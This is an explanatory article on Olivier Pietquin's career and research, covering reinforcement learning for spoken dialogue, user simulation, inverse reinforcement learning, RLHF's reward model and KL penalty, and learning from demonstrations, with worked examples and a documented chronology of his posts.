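# Olivier Pietquin: a career in reinforcement learning, from spoken dialogue to language models

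## Posts, dates and what documents them

Olivier Pietquin is an electrical engineer and computer scientist, trained in Belgium, who works on reinforcement learning. In this branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. He took his doctorate at Mons in 2004 with a thesis on programs that converse with people, taught in France at Metz and Lille, then spent more than eight years at DeepMind, Google and Cohere. He now directs AI research at the Earth Species Project, a non-profit that uses machine learning to study animal communication.

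Pietquin's career is relevant to language models because chatbot companies use reinforcement learning in the later stages of training, to move a model from continuing text towards giving answers that people prefer. He was applying the same method to dialogue when conversational programs could do little more than take a booking. Two of the difficulties he faced then remain, since a program still needs far more practice conversations than people are willing to have, and it is still hard to define a score for a good conversation.

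### Reinforcement learning and human feedback

A commuter in a new town is working out how to reach the office. At any moment the commuter is in some state, such as at home or at the station. Each state has actions to choose from. An action leads with some probability to another state and brings a reward, a number that training tries to raise. Here the reward could be minus the minutes spent. The commuter's rule for choosing actions, such as "tram to the station, then the train", is called a policy.

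States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of such a task. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the commuter got there. Geist, Piot and Pietquin (2016), in *Should one minimize the expected Bellman residual or maximize the mean value?*, add a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The value function of a policy $\pi$ is then the total discounted reward to expect from a state $s$:

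$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R(S_t, A_t) \,\Big|\, S_0 = s\Big]$$

*Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an introductory text that Pietquin co-wrote, uses the recursive form of this quantity, the Bellman equation:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R(s,A) + \gamma\, v_\pi(S')\big]$$

The value of being in a place equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next place, $S'$. Suppose a commuter takes a tram to the station, which takes 10 minutes, and then a train, which takes 20 minutes on four days out of five and 40 on the fifth. The train averages 24 minutes, so being at the station has a value of −24. Discounting hardly matters on such a short journey, so being at home has a value of −10 − 24 = −34. If driving takes 36 minutes on average, the tram and train are faster. The commuter can learn this from a record of past trips, without a timetable, but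 has to drive often enough to find out that driving is worse.

Some algorithms estimate values and choose the action with the highest estimate. Others adjust the policy directly, making actions that turned out well more probable, which is the usual approach with language models. For a language model, the state is the text so far, an action is the next word or piece of a word, and the policy is the probabilities the model gives to possible answers. The reward is the hard part, because there is no simple way to measure the quality of an answer.

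Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets its reward from people's comparisons. Engineers show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to score answers in line with those choices. The usual assumption is that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

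where $r$ is the score. A lead of one point therefore corresponds to a 73% chance that a person picks that answer. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

for prompts $x$ and answers $y$. The second term is the KL penalty, a cost that grows as the trained policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference policy, normally the same model before this stage of training. The number $\beta$ sets how heavy the cost is. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards strange texts that the reward model happens to score highly and that no person would choose, because the reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those that people compared.

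### From Mons to the Earth Species Project

The Org, a site that collects companies' organisation charts, has the fullest chronology of Pietquin's posts in its profile *Olivier Pietquin*. The profile gives months for many posts but cites no sources for them. Two shorter accounts come from institutions with direct knowledge of him. One is the staff page *Olivier Pietquin* from his employer, Earth Species Project, and the other is an article for the University of Mons, Brognaux (2019), in *L'intelligence artificielle Made in UMONS*.

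| Dates | Post or qualification | Biographies that give it |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Doctorate, Faculté Polytechnique de Mons | Brognaux; Earth Species Project and The Org without a year |
| No date | Habilitation in computer science, Université Paul Sabatier, Toulouse | The Org |
| Before Lille | Teaching post, Supélec, Metz | None by name |
| No date | Full member and computer science coordinator, CNRS–Georgia Tech unit | The Org |
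| No date | Fellow, Institut universitaire de France | The Org |
| From October 2013, now on leave | Professor, University of Lille | The Org |
| From 2016 | Research scientist, DeepMind | Earth Species Project; Brognaux; The Org without a year |
| November 2017 to August 2019 | Lecturer (*chargé de cours*), École Polytechnique | The Org |
| February 2018 to December 2023 | Google, with Google DeepMind from May 2023 | The Org; Earth Species Project and Brognaux name Google Brain without a start date |
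| December 2023 to December 2024 | Director of reinforcement learning and interaction research, Cohere | The Org |
| From September 2023 | AI research director and visiting faculty, Earth Species Project | The Org; Earth Species Project without a date |

The year of the doctorate is reliable because it comes from the university that grew out of the Mons faculty. The habilitation, the French qualification for supervising doctoral students, is less certain because The Org is the only source for it.

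Pietquin's years at Supélec, an engineering school with a campus in Metz, are the least documented in the biographies. The Org omits the school, and the Earth Species Project describes his whole academic career only as "Professor of signal processing and machine learning in France". There is indirect evidence in a 2016 paper, in which Matthieu Geist and colleagues gave Geist's address as the joint unit of the CNRS, France's national research organisation, and the Georgia Institute of Technology, at CentraleSupélec in Metz. CentraleSupélec is the name Supélec took after a merger. Because the unit and the school shared a site, it is plausible that Pietquin joined the unit while teaching there, but the address is not evidence that he held the title of coordinator.

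Lille is much better documented, apart from the month he started. The university's record of *Softened approximate policy iteration for Markov games* (Pérolat, Piot and colleagues, 2016), a paper for a conference that opened on 19 June 2016, lists him at the university, in its computing laboratory CRIStAL, and in SequeL, a team on sequential learning run jointly with Inria, the French national institute for computer science. The record also lists the Institut universitaire de France, which gives selected academics more time for research. *Learning Nash Equilibrium for General-Sum Markov Games from Batch Data* (Pérolat, Strub and colleagues, 2016), dated 28 June, also lists the fellowship beside his name, so he very probably held it in mid-2016. French professors can keep a university post while they work in industry, which would explain his long leave from Lille. Geist did the same when he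 went to Google Brain in Paris in September 2018 on secondment from the University of Lorraine, according to the biography *Matthieu Geist*.

Pietquin had joined DeepMind by 24 June 2016, the date of the paper with Geist and Piot, which lists addresses for him at both Lille and "Google DeepMind, London". The Lille record of the conference paper has no DeepMind address, perhaps because he and his co-authors submitted it before he moved, or because the university recorded only his French affiliations. The record therefore does not show which month he joined. The "Google DeepMind" on the June papers is DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014 and that was already using this name in 2016. The present Google DeepMind dates from April 2023, when Google merged the laboratory with its own research group, Google Brain.

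There is reasonable evidence that Pietquin moved to Google Brain in Paris in February 2018. A talk notice dated 21 March 2018, *Seminar by Olivier Pietquin, Friday 23/3 at Inria* (Bietti, 2018), introduced him as "from Google". This suggests the move but doesn't prove it, since a speaker from Google-owned DeepMind might have been introduced the same way. By October 2019, Brognaux described him as one of the technical leads of Google Brain in Paris. The statement that he was Google Brain's first hire in France comes from the Earth Species Project, not from Google. His May 2023 start at Google DeepMind was most likely a change of name rather than of job, because it came a month after the merger and The Org lists him at Google without a break until December.

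If The Org is right, Pietquin began at the Earth Species Project in September 2023, three months before he left Google, and kept that role throughout his year at Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models for businesses. His double title at the Earth Species Project suggests that he may have started as visiting faculty, a part-time arrangement, and become research director later, with The Org giving the earlier date for both. His publications fit this reading. CSAuthors' *Olivier Pietquin* counts at least 216 papers from 2002 to 2025, and none of the titles before 2025 is about animal sounds. One of the 2025 papers, on a language model for animal sounds called NatureLM-audio, went to a conference whose deadline fell in autumn 2024, so he was probably working with the Earth Species Project before The Org's end date for Cohere.

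These biographies provide no second source for the Cohere dates. Neither The Org nor the Earth Species Project mentions a change of post in 2026, but both pages are undated and could predate a recent move.

### The AlphaGo claim

In the Mons article, Brognaux also makes the much larger claim that Pietquin's work allowed him to join DeepMind in 2016 and launch research there that founded today's deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which use neural networks. Brognaux adds in parentheses, "qui ont permis à AlphaGo de battre Lee Sedol au jeu de Go" ("which allowed AlphaGo to beat Lee Sedol at Go"). AlphaGo was DeepMind's Go program, and Lee was one of the best players in the world.

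If "which" refers to Pietquin's research, the dates rule the claim out. AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1 between 9 and 15 March 2016. Even if Pietquin had started on 1 January, he would have had less than ten weeks to launch a line of research and get it into the program. AlphaGo had already beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and DeepMind published AlphaGo's algorithms in *Nature* on 27 January 2016. CSAuthors lists no AlphaGo paper by Pietquin in 2016 or 2017, so he does not appear to have been an author of that article.

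His papers from June 2016 were about other problems. Geist and colleagues compared two ways of searching for a good policy. One raises the policy's average value directly, and the other shrinks its Bellman residual, which is how much its value would improve if it took the best available action for one step and then carried on as before. In theory, shrinking the residual looked better because the worst-case error grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$ rather than with the square of that number, a factor of 100 instead of 10,000 at the discount of 0.99 that they used. On 100 small, randomly generated decision problems, however, raising the average value came much closer to the best possible result. The difference vanished only when they weighted states by how often an optimal policy visits them, which requires already knowing that policy. Pérolat, Strub and colleagues studied games, looking for Nash equilibria,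 combinations of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Their method was deep reinforcement learning, since it trained neural networks on recorded play, but they tested it on randomly generated games rather than Go, and the paper came out more than three months after the match.

The French can also be read more mildly, with "which" referring to deep reinforcement learning algorithms in general. On that reading the parenthesis is true, because AlphaGo did use deep reinforcement learning, but the sentence still credits Pietquin with research that founded the field, and his work came too late for that. His paper with Pérolat and colleagues cites 2013 work by Volodymyr Mnih and others as the success that showed neural networks could estimate values in video games.

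Pietquin also contributed to deep reinforcement learning at DeepMind in 2017. One contribution was a method for starting a program off with recorded examples of an expert at work. Another, noisy networks, adds adjustable randomness to a neural network so that it tries a wider range of actions. Trea's patent list, *Olivier Claude Pietquin*, includes DeepMind patents on both subjects. They were granted in 2024, after he had left Google, so their dates don't mean he later returned to DeepMind.

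## Learning to hold a conversation: Mons and Metz

In the early 2000s, designers of automated booking lines wrote rules for when to ask a question, check an answer or end the conversation, then tried the rules on users and rewrote them. Pietquin's thesis at Mons, *A Framework for Unsupervised Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2004), was about letting a program find the rules itself by practising on simulated conversations. "Unsupervised" means that nobody gives the program examples of ideal conversations. In *Optimising Spoken Dialogue Strategies within the Reinforcement Learning Paradigm* (2008), Pietquin explained that such examples hardly exist, because users can readily criticise what went wrong but can't say what the perfect sequence of exchanges would have been.

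### Dialogue as a Markov decision process

Pietquin and Renals (2002), in *ASR System Modeling for Automatic Evaluation and Optimization of Dialogue Systems*, credit Esther Levin and Roberto Pieraccini with bringing reinforcement learning to dialogue. Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert (2000), in *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies*, then showed how to describe a dialogue system as a Markov decision process. The state is the information the system has gathered so far, an action is the next thing it says or looks up, and the reward combines whatever the designer cares about.

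A system selling train tickets, for example, needs a departure city, an arrival city and a time. Researchers call these slots, and the simplest state records only which slots are full. This state has the Markov property only if the order in which the user filled the slots doesn't matter, which Pietquin calls a strong assumption.

An invented example shows the kind of choice that such a system has to learn. It must understand one item, say a destination. Each turn costs 1 and a successful booking earns 20. If the speech recogniser is right 80% of the time, asking once and acting on the answer yields 0.8 × 20 − 1 = 15 on average. The system could instead read the answer back for confirmation and ask again after each error, so that every attempt takes two turns. Assuming that it always hears the "yes" or "no" correctly, and leaving out discounting, the value $V$ of this policy satisfies

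$$V = -2 + 0.8 \times 20 + 0.2\,V$$

which gives 17.5, so confirming is better. With accuracy $p$, acting at once is worth $20p - 1$ and confirming is worth $20 - 2/p$. Above about 94% accuracy, acting at once is better.

The best policy therefore depends on how often the recogniser makes mistakes, and a system trained in a simulation without those mistakes will learn the wrong one.

### Simulated users and simulated mishearing

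Learning from real callers was impractical because a standard system needed tens of thousands of dialogues, and many of its early experiments would have made no sense to the caller. Levin and her colleagues had already used simulated users for this reason. Pietquin wanted a more realistic simulation, with a separate statistical model for each part of the exchange. Engineers would be able to tune each model by hand or fit it to data.

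He published the full system with Thierry Dutoit, a speech-synthesis specialist at Mons. In Pietquin and Dutoit (2006), *A probabilistic framework for dialog simulation and optimal strategy learning*, the user is a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by probabilities. The network works with intentions rather than sounds or sentences, so that "I'd like to buy a desktop computer" becomes buy(desktop). After a system action $a$, it draws the user's knowledge $k$, goal $g$ and reply $u$ according to

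$$P(u, g, k \mid a) = P(k \mid a)\; P(g \mid k)\; P(u \mid g, k, a)$$

The system's question changes what the user knows, which may change the user's goal. The user's reply depends on the question, the knowledge and the goal. Because the goal persists from turn to turn, a simulated traveller whose goal is to reach Edinburgh doesn't ask for Paris two questions later.

The speech recognition model predicts errors from how similarly the possible words are articulated, so a question with similar-sounding answers produces more mistakes. It also generates confidence scores like those a real recogniser assigns to its results. *Dynamic Bayesian Networks for NLU Simulation with Application to Dialog Optimal Strategy* added errors of understanding, where the recogniser gets the words right but the system misinterprets them. In both papers, the simulations also showed where dialogues tended to go wrong,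 which helps designers even if they write the final rules by hand.

The weak point was the data behind the user model. Pietquin first set the model's probabilities by hand, and he and his colleagues only later fit them to 1,234 recorded dialogues between people and a tourist-information system.

### An experiment with 350 computers

An experiment in the 2008 chapter shows how much the learned policy depends on the reward. The task was to help a customer find a computer in a database of 350 configurations. Seven items described each computer, its type (notebook or desktop) and six features such as brand and memory size. The system could greet the customer, ask open or specific questions, confirm one answer or all of them, ask the customer to relax a requirement, query the database, or close by presenting the last results. For each item, the state recorded whether the system had no value, an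 uncertain one or a confident one, which makes $3^7$ = 2,187 states.

The reward rose with task success and recognition confidence and fell with the length of the dialogue. Task success was the number of items, out of seven, on which the machines the system presented matched the customer's wishes. Pietquin trained the system on at least 10,000 simulated dialogues for each of three set-ups, then tested each learned policy on 10,000 more.

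| What the reward counted | User turns | Database queries | Best match | Average match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best match; user turns | 2.25 | 1.10 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Average match; user turns | 5.75 | 3.13 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| Average match; all system turns, including queries | 6.77 | 1.22 | 6.6 | 6.1 |

With the reward in the top row, the system learned to greet the customer, ask for a single detail and read out every product that matched. In one sample dialogue, the customer asks for a notebook and the system presents all 97 of them. The list almost certainly includes the right one, so the dialogue gets an excellent score, but it is far too long to read out over the telephone.

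Scoring the average match removed the incentive to do this. Pietquin also added a variable to the state for whether the last query had returned too many results, so the improvement in the second row isn't due to the reward alone. The new reward was still essential, because the old one didn't penalise a long list even if the system could detect it. The system now asked about further preferences, confirmed them and, in the sample dialogue, presented three machines. When database queries also counted towards length, it made fewer of them and asked more questions first.

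Designers could base the reward on users' opinions. They asked people to rate a system on about nine statements after using it, then used regression to find how much weight to give duration, errors and task success when predicting those ratings. This method is an early relative of the reward model in RLHF, although it fitted only a few weights, for measures the designers had already chosen.

### The objection to simulated users

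Every figure in the table comes from the simulator used to train the policies. Errors in the simulator can lead to a worse policy, and testing on the same simulator can't reveal them. Suppose that in the invented example the simulator is set to 97% recognition accuracy when the true figure is 80%. The system learns to act at once and scores 18.4 in simulation. With real callers it scores 15, while a better policy would have scored 17.5.

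Pietquin and his co-authors made this criticism themselves. In *Sparse Approximate Dynamic Programming for Dialog Management*, Chandramohan, Geist and Pietquin (2010) noted that the learned strategy varies with the choice of user model and that researchers did not agree on which model was best. Two years later, Pietquin and Hastie (2012) reported in *A survey on metrics for the evaluation of user simulations* that there was still no standard way to measure the quality of a user model. Many measures compare simulated dialogues with recorded ones and penalise any difference, even though researchers need simulation to produce dialogues that are missing from the records.

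The obvious alternative was to learn from recordings of real conversations. Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) argued against this in *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques for reinforcement-learning of dialogue management strategies*, because the available collections were far too small and the best strategy might not appear in a fixed collection of any size. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because a learning algorithm can combine a good opening from one dialogue with a good ending from another, so no single recording has to contain the whole strategy. But each step does have to appear in a similar enough situation, and recordings of a system that always followed the same script will not contain the alternatives.

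### Batch learning from recorded dialogues

In Metz, Pietquin worked on this alternative with Matthieu Geist and a doctoral student, Senthilkumar Chandramohan. Their methods estimate an action value $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best actions from then on. One of them, fitted-Q, starts with a rough guess at $Q$ and goes through the recorded turns. For a turn in which action $a$ in state $s$ brought reward $r$ and led to state $s'$, it computes a target

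$$r + \gamma \max_b Q(s', b)$$

It then adjusts $Q$ to fit all the targets as closely as possible, recomputes them with the improved $Q$, and repeats until $Q$ changes little. Because the maximum in the formula refers to the best next action, regardless of which action the recorded system took, the method can learn a good policy from recordings of a mediocre one.

In their 2010 paper, Chandramohan and colleagues tested this on a system that recommends restaurants by location, cuisine and price. The system had 13 actions and received its reward at the end of the dialogue: 25 for each correct slot, −75 for each wrong one and −300 for each empty one. The team generated 56,485 dialogues, or 393,896 turns, and trained on samples of 1,000 to 50,000 turns. Policies trained on a few thousand turns clearly beat a simple handwritten one. Pietquin, Geist and colleagues extended the work in *Sample-efficient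 batch reinforcement learning for dialogue management optimization* (2011) and reported good policies from a few hundred dialogues. The 2010 dialogues averaged seven turns, so a few hundred dialogues is consistent with the earlier figure of a few thousand turns.

This was a large saving, but it did not show that the method works on recordings of human users. The 2010 dialogues came from a simulated user, which let the team vary the amount of data and test the policies often enough. The recorded system also chose its actions at random 90% of the time, which gave the algorithm many alternatives to learn from. No company would use such a system with its callers, and recordings of a sensible system would contain far less variety.

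### Geist and Kalman Temporal Differences

Before he worked on dialogue, Geist did a doctorate funded by the steel company ArcelorMittal, testing his method on a simulated problem of managing gas flows at a steelworks. He completed it in Metz in 2009, with Pietquin as co-supervisor. He obtained a permanent post at Supélec in early 2010, according to *Contrôle optimal et apprentissage automatique, applications aux interactions homme-machine* (Geist, 2016), the dissertation for his habilitation at Lille. Pietquin was on the habilitation jury. Geist later moved from Lorraine to Google Brain, where he was one of the first members in France, and then spent some time at Cohere. He is now a principal scientist at the Earth Species Project, according to his biography there, *Matthieu Geist*. Pietquin also went to all three organisations after Lille.

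The main result of his thesis was Kalman Temporal Differences. A Kalman filter is a standard tool for estimating something hidden from noisy measurements, such as the position of an aircraft from radar echoes. Geist and Pietquin treated the parameters $\theta$ of the value function as the hidden quantity and the rewards as the measurements. The link between them is the Bellman equation, rearranged so that the reward stands alone:

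$$r_i = Q_\theta(s_i, a_i) - \gamma \max_b Q_\theta(s_{i+1}, b) + \text{noise}$$

The reward for a step is the value before it minus the discounted value after it. The commuter's home had a value of −34 and the station had a value of −24, so the reward for the tram ride between them must have been −10.

Pietquin, Geist and Chandramohan (2011), in *Sample Efficient On-Line Learning of Optimal Dialogue Policies with Kalman Temporal Differences*, applied the method to dialogue. After each turn, the algorithm uses its current parameters to predict the reward $\hat r$, then compares the prediction with the reward $r$ that arrived. It corrects the parameters in proportion to the surprise, and it reduces its uncertainty $P$ about them:

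$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + K(r - \hat r), \qquad P \leftarrow P - K P_r K^{\top}$$

Here $P_r$ is the variance of the predicted reward. The gain $K$ sets the size of the correction, and it is larger when the parameters are more uncertain.

In the invented example, acting at once earns a reward of 19 if the recogniser was right and −1 if it was wrong, so single rewards have a variance of 64. Suppose the system's first estimate of this action's value is 10, with the same variance. The gain is 64/(64 + 64), or one half. A reward of 19 moves the estimate halfway, to 14.5, and the variance of the estimate falls to 32. The gain for the next reward is then 32/(32 + 64), or one third.

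This suits scarce human data because early dialogues, which carry the most information, produce the largest corrections. The algorithm tracks how errors in different parameters are related, so a single reward can improve several estimates. It learns after every turn, even while a different, acceptable policy controls the dialogue. It also lets the parameters drift slowly, which helps when callers change their habits as they get used to the system.

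The 2011 paper compared four algorithms on the restaurant task, using a value function with 351 parameters. The team trained each algorithm eight times on 50,000 simulated turns and tested each policy 50 times. The Kalman method reached a near-optimal policy after about 500 turns, or roughly 100 dialogues. Fitted-Q and another batch method needed at least about 5,000 turns to produce a stable result, though their final policies were slightly better. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that corrects its estimates by a preset fraction, was still worse than the handwritten policy after all 50,000 turns.

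Pietquin and colleagues compared their result with the more than 700,000 dialogues that Levin's group had needed for a three-slot task. The tasks differed, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but the comparison with Q-learning used identical data and supports the same conclusion. As in the batch experiments, the users were simulated and the data included random actions. A hundred dialogues is few enough to collect from people, but the researchers did not do so.

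The method stores a table of how each parameter's error relates to every other's, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of parameters. The table has about 123,000 entries for 351 parameters, but would need a billion billion for a language model with a billion parameters.

### CLASSiC and the use of uncertainty

Much of this research was part of CLASSiC, a European project on spoken dialogue that ran for three years from March 2008. Supélec's partners were Heriot-Watt University, the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Geneva, and France Telecom. *Online adaptation of dialogue systems* (Jurčíček, Gašić and colleagues, 2011), one of the project's final reports, describes another use for the Kalman method's uncertainty. A learning system has to choose between the action that looks best and one it has hardly tried. It can use the uncertainty to explore where its estimates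 are uncertain, instead of acting at random. In simulation, this produced a fairly good policy within a few hundred turns, even when the system chose its own actions as it learned.

Lucie Daubigney, whose doctorate Geist co-supervised from 2010 to 2013, worked on this use of uncertainty. *A Comprehensive Reinforcement Learning Framework for Dialogue Management Optimisation*, which she wrote with Geist and colleagues, addressed efficient use of data, exploration and changing user behaviour in a single framework. Geist acknowledges that the group's results on learning during live conversation came from simulations, although the goal was to work with real users.

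CLASSiC did produce evidence from real callers, with a different algorithm. France Telecom tested learning on a telephone service that booked repair appointments and took more than 8,000 calls a month. According to Jurčíček and colleagues, the learning version performed significantly better than the handwritten one. The algorithm chose only among alternatives that developers had written, so callers could never hear anything the developers had not approved. This made learning on live calls acceptable, but it also ruled out strategies the developers had not thought of.

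### Simulated users with goals of their own

The Metz group also responded to the objection by building better simulated users. Most user models reproduced the statistics of recorded dialogues, such as how often people answer a question directly. In *User simulation in dialogue systems using inverse reinforcement learning*, Chandramohan, Geist and colleagues (2011) treated the human caller as an expert to imitate. Inverse reinforcement learning uses people's behaviour to infer the reward they seem to pursue, and the simulated user then acts to obtain that reward.

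A simulated user of this kind should cope better with an unfamiliar system. If the system starts asking different questions, past reply frequencies are a poor guide to what people will do, but a simulated user with a goal can work out a new way to reach it. Pietquin (2013), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for interactive systems*, applied the idea to co-adaptation, in which the person and the machine each adjust to the other. *Behavior Specific User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* addressed another weakness. A collection of dialogues mixes different kinds of caller, and a model of their average may resemble none of them, so the paper separated the kinds and built a simulated user for each. The inferred goals can still be wrong, so the original objection is weaker but still applies.

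In the title of a 2012 thesis, Chandramohan asked whether dialogue systems still needed user simulation. Researchers kept using it, and some tested the resulting policies on people. *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation* (2018) compared two policies, one trained with a neural network that had learned to imitate users from real dialogues and the other with a popular simulator of an older type. The first policy did better with real users. This supports the critics' point that the choice of simulator affects the result, and Pietquin's original bet that a realistic simulator is worth building.

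## Learning from demonstrations and staying near a reference policy: Metz, Lille and Google

Between 2012 and 2014 Pietquin's group in Metz worked on an on-screen character that had to laugh at the right moments. The work was part of ILHAIRE, a European project on laughter between people and computers, whose ten partners included Supélec, Lille and Pietquin's old university at Mons. Nobody had a list of what this task required, whereas the designer of a booking line can list what a good call involves, such as correct details and few questions.

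Geist describes one of the project's scenarios, in which a person and the character watch the same funny video. The program decides whether the character laughs, based on whether and how hard the person is laughing and whether annotators marked that part of the video as funny. In the other scenario, the character asks questions that one person must answer without saying "yes" or "no", while a second person looks on. It is hard to decide how many points a well-timed laugh should earn, but easy to put a person in the character's place and record when that person laughs. Such recordings are demonstrations, which are examples of an expert doing the task.

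### Copying the expert or inferring the reward

A program can use demonstrations in two ways. It can copy the expert by learning which action goes with which situation, or it can infer the expert's reward through inverse reinforcement learning, as the Metz group did for its simulated callers, and then look for a policy that earns that reward.

When a commuter takes the tram and then the train, an observer who copies the commuter learns to go to the tram stop, while one who infers the reward learns that the commuter wants a short journey. If repairs add ten minutes to the tram ride, the first observer still takes the tram, but the second works out that driving is now faster.

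Inferring a reward is hard because many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since it makes every policy equally good. Most early algorithms guessed a reward, found the best policy for it, compared that policy with the expert's, adjusted the guess and repeated. Each round required solving a complete reinforcement learning problem, which was impractical for the laughter project because it had limited recordings and no good simulator of a person being amused.

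### Inverse reinforcement learning as classification

Klein, Geist and colleagues, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification* (2012), found a way to avoid the repeated search. Edouard Klein was a doctoral student whom Geist and Pietquin helped to supervise, and both Pietquin and another student, Bilal Piot, were co-authors. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features of the state, $R_\theta(s) = \sum_i \theta_i \phi_i(s)$. The value of an action is then a weighted sum too, with the same weights:

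$$Q_\theta(s,a) = \sum_i \theta_i\, \mu_i(s,a)$$

Here $\mu_i(s,a)$ is the discounted total of feature $i$ to expect after taking action $a$ and then behaving like the expert.

Suppose the tram and train take 34 minutes and cost €3, while a taxi takes 25 minutes and costs €9. A commuter who chooses the tram and train declines to pay €6 to save 9 minutes, so they must value a minute at less than 67 cents. Each further choice narrows the range of possible values.

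A classifier, an algorithm that learns to assign labels to inputs, can do this for thousands of choices at once, with the states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. It looks for weights that give the expert's action the highest score in each recorded state, and those weights define the reward. The method only has to estimate the totals $\mu$ for the expert's policy. It never has to find the best policy for a trial reward, although a program that will act on the final reward still needs one such search at the end.

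Klein and colleagues proved that the expert's policy is close to optimal for the inferred reward $R$, provided that two errors are small:

$$0 \le \mathbb{E}\big[v^*_R(s) - v^E_R(s)\big] \le \frac{C}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_Q + \frac{2\gamma \|R\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_c\right)$$

The middle term is how much an optimal policy would beat the expert by, averaged over the states the expert visits. The classifier's error rate is $\varepsilon_c$, $\varepsilon_Q$ comes from errors in the estimated totals, and $\|R\|_\infty$ is the size of the largest reward. The constant $C$ grows if an optimal policy would often visit states that the expert rarely does. The zero reward satisfies the inequality trivially, but a classifier is very unlikely to produce it, because with all weights at zero it would choose actions at random. A more serious limitation is that the guarantee concerns the inferred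 reward, so a program that maximises $R$ could still do badly by the reward the expert had in mind.

The test used a simulated three-lane motorway and an expert driver derived from a hand-written reward. This reward favoured speed and penalised leaving the road and, more heavily, collisions. With about 100 recorded steps, the new method did as well as an older algorithm that had a complete model of the traffic and solved the driving problem for 70 rewards in turn, and it was about 100 times faster. A classifier that copied the expert did worse with 400 steps than the new method did with about ten.

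These results relied on an assumption that the theorem does not cover. The recordings contained only the expert's own actions, so the researchers assumed that any other action would only delay the expert's by one step. With this assumption, the classifier in effect gives high rewards to situations the expert tends to reach. This is a sensible guess for a good driver, but it gives no information about how bad other actions are.

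### When a reward is worth inferring

Copying demonstrations with a classifier requires no further search after training. In *Learning from Demonstrations* (2013), Piot, Geist and Pietquin therefore examined when inferring a reward justifies the extra work.

They proved that, for any reward, a copying policy falls short of the expert by at most $2\|R\|_\infty\,\varepsilon_c/(1-\gamma)^2$, averaged over the states that the expert visits. This guarantee is stronger than the 2012 one, which has an additional error term and holds only for the inferred reward. But neither bound is tight enough to decide between the two approaches. At their discount factor of 0.99, the copying bound is $20{,}000\,\varepsilon_c$ times the largest reward. No two policies can differ by more than 200 times the largest reward, so the bound is uninformative unless the classifier errs in fewer than 1% of states.

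Their experiments used 100 randomly generated decision problems with 50 to 100 states and 5 to 10 actions. For each problem, they computed an optimal policy to serve as the expert and recorded 50 to 500 of its steps. They compared a classifier that copied the expert with two inverse methods, including the one from 2012. They then changed the transition probabilities, without changing which states each action could lead to, and tested again.

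| The expert's hidden reward | Original problem | Changed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A random value for every state and action | Copying better with enough data | Copying better |
| Zero for at least 98% of state–action pairs | Inferring better | Inferring better than even a perfect copy, with enough data |
| Depends only on the state | Inferring better, by a wider margin | Inferring better than even a perfect copy, with less data |

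A mistake does little harm when every action brings some reward, because the next state offers similar chances. But when rewards are rare, a single mistake can lead away from all of them, and a classifier that treats each choice separately ignores this. Whether a reward is worth inferring therefore depends on the reward itself, which the designer doesn't know.

The comparison also gave the inverse methods an advantage, because the researchers used the exact transition probabilities to turn an inferred reward into a policy. The copying classifier never had those probabilities. This is a fair way to test the quality of the inferred reward, but a team with only recordings of people laughing would have to estimate the probabilities too, and could lose some of the benefit.

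The group's next method was a compromise between copying the expert and inferring the expert's reward. Any set of action scores implies a reward, through the same rearranged Bellman equation that the Kalman method used. In *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning* (2014), Piot, Geist and Pietquin trained a classifier to copy the expert and penalised it if the implied reward was complicated. According to Geist, this usually did better than either copying or inferring alone, though it had no theoretical guarantee and still performed poorly when the probabilities changed. The laughing character was one of the reasons for developing these methods, but Geist gives no scores for its laughter.

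### Piot and the move to DeepMind

Between 2011 and 2014, Piot wrote his thesis in Metz on learning from fixed data with expert demonstrations. Pietquin directed the thesis and Geist co-directed it, according to Geist's list of doctoral students. Piot then worked at Lille, where Pietquin was already a professor, and by April 2017 both were at DeepMind.

Much of Piot's later work concerns human preferences. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023), by Azar, Rowland, Piot and colleagues, showed that a popular way of training directly on comparisons can make the KL penalty ineffective when the recorded choices are nearly unanimous, and proposed an alternative. Piot also co-wrote *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which looks for a policy whose answers people prefer to those of any other policy, instead of giving each answer a single score.

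His doctoral work also led to a method for tasks that have both a reward and demonstrations. In 2014 he, Geist and Pietquin trained action values to satisfy the Bellman equation as closely as possible, while requiring the expert's action to score higher than the others by a set margin. Increasing the weight on the demonstrations from zero to a very large value moved the method from ordinary reinforcement learning to pure copying.

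### Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) extended this combination to neural networks. Pietquin and Piot were among the authors, and the conference version came out in 2018. The method built on DQN, a DeepMind program that learned Atari video games by estimating the value of each joystick action from the screen. DQN needed many millions of steps to learn and played very badly for most of them, which is harmless in a game but would do harm in a data centre or a car.

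The new method trains the network to lower a sum of four losses:

$$J(Q) = J_1(Q) + J_{10}(Q) + J_E(Q) + 10^{-5} J_{L2}(Q)$$

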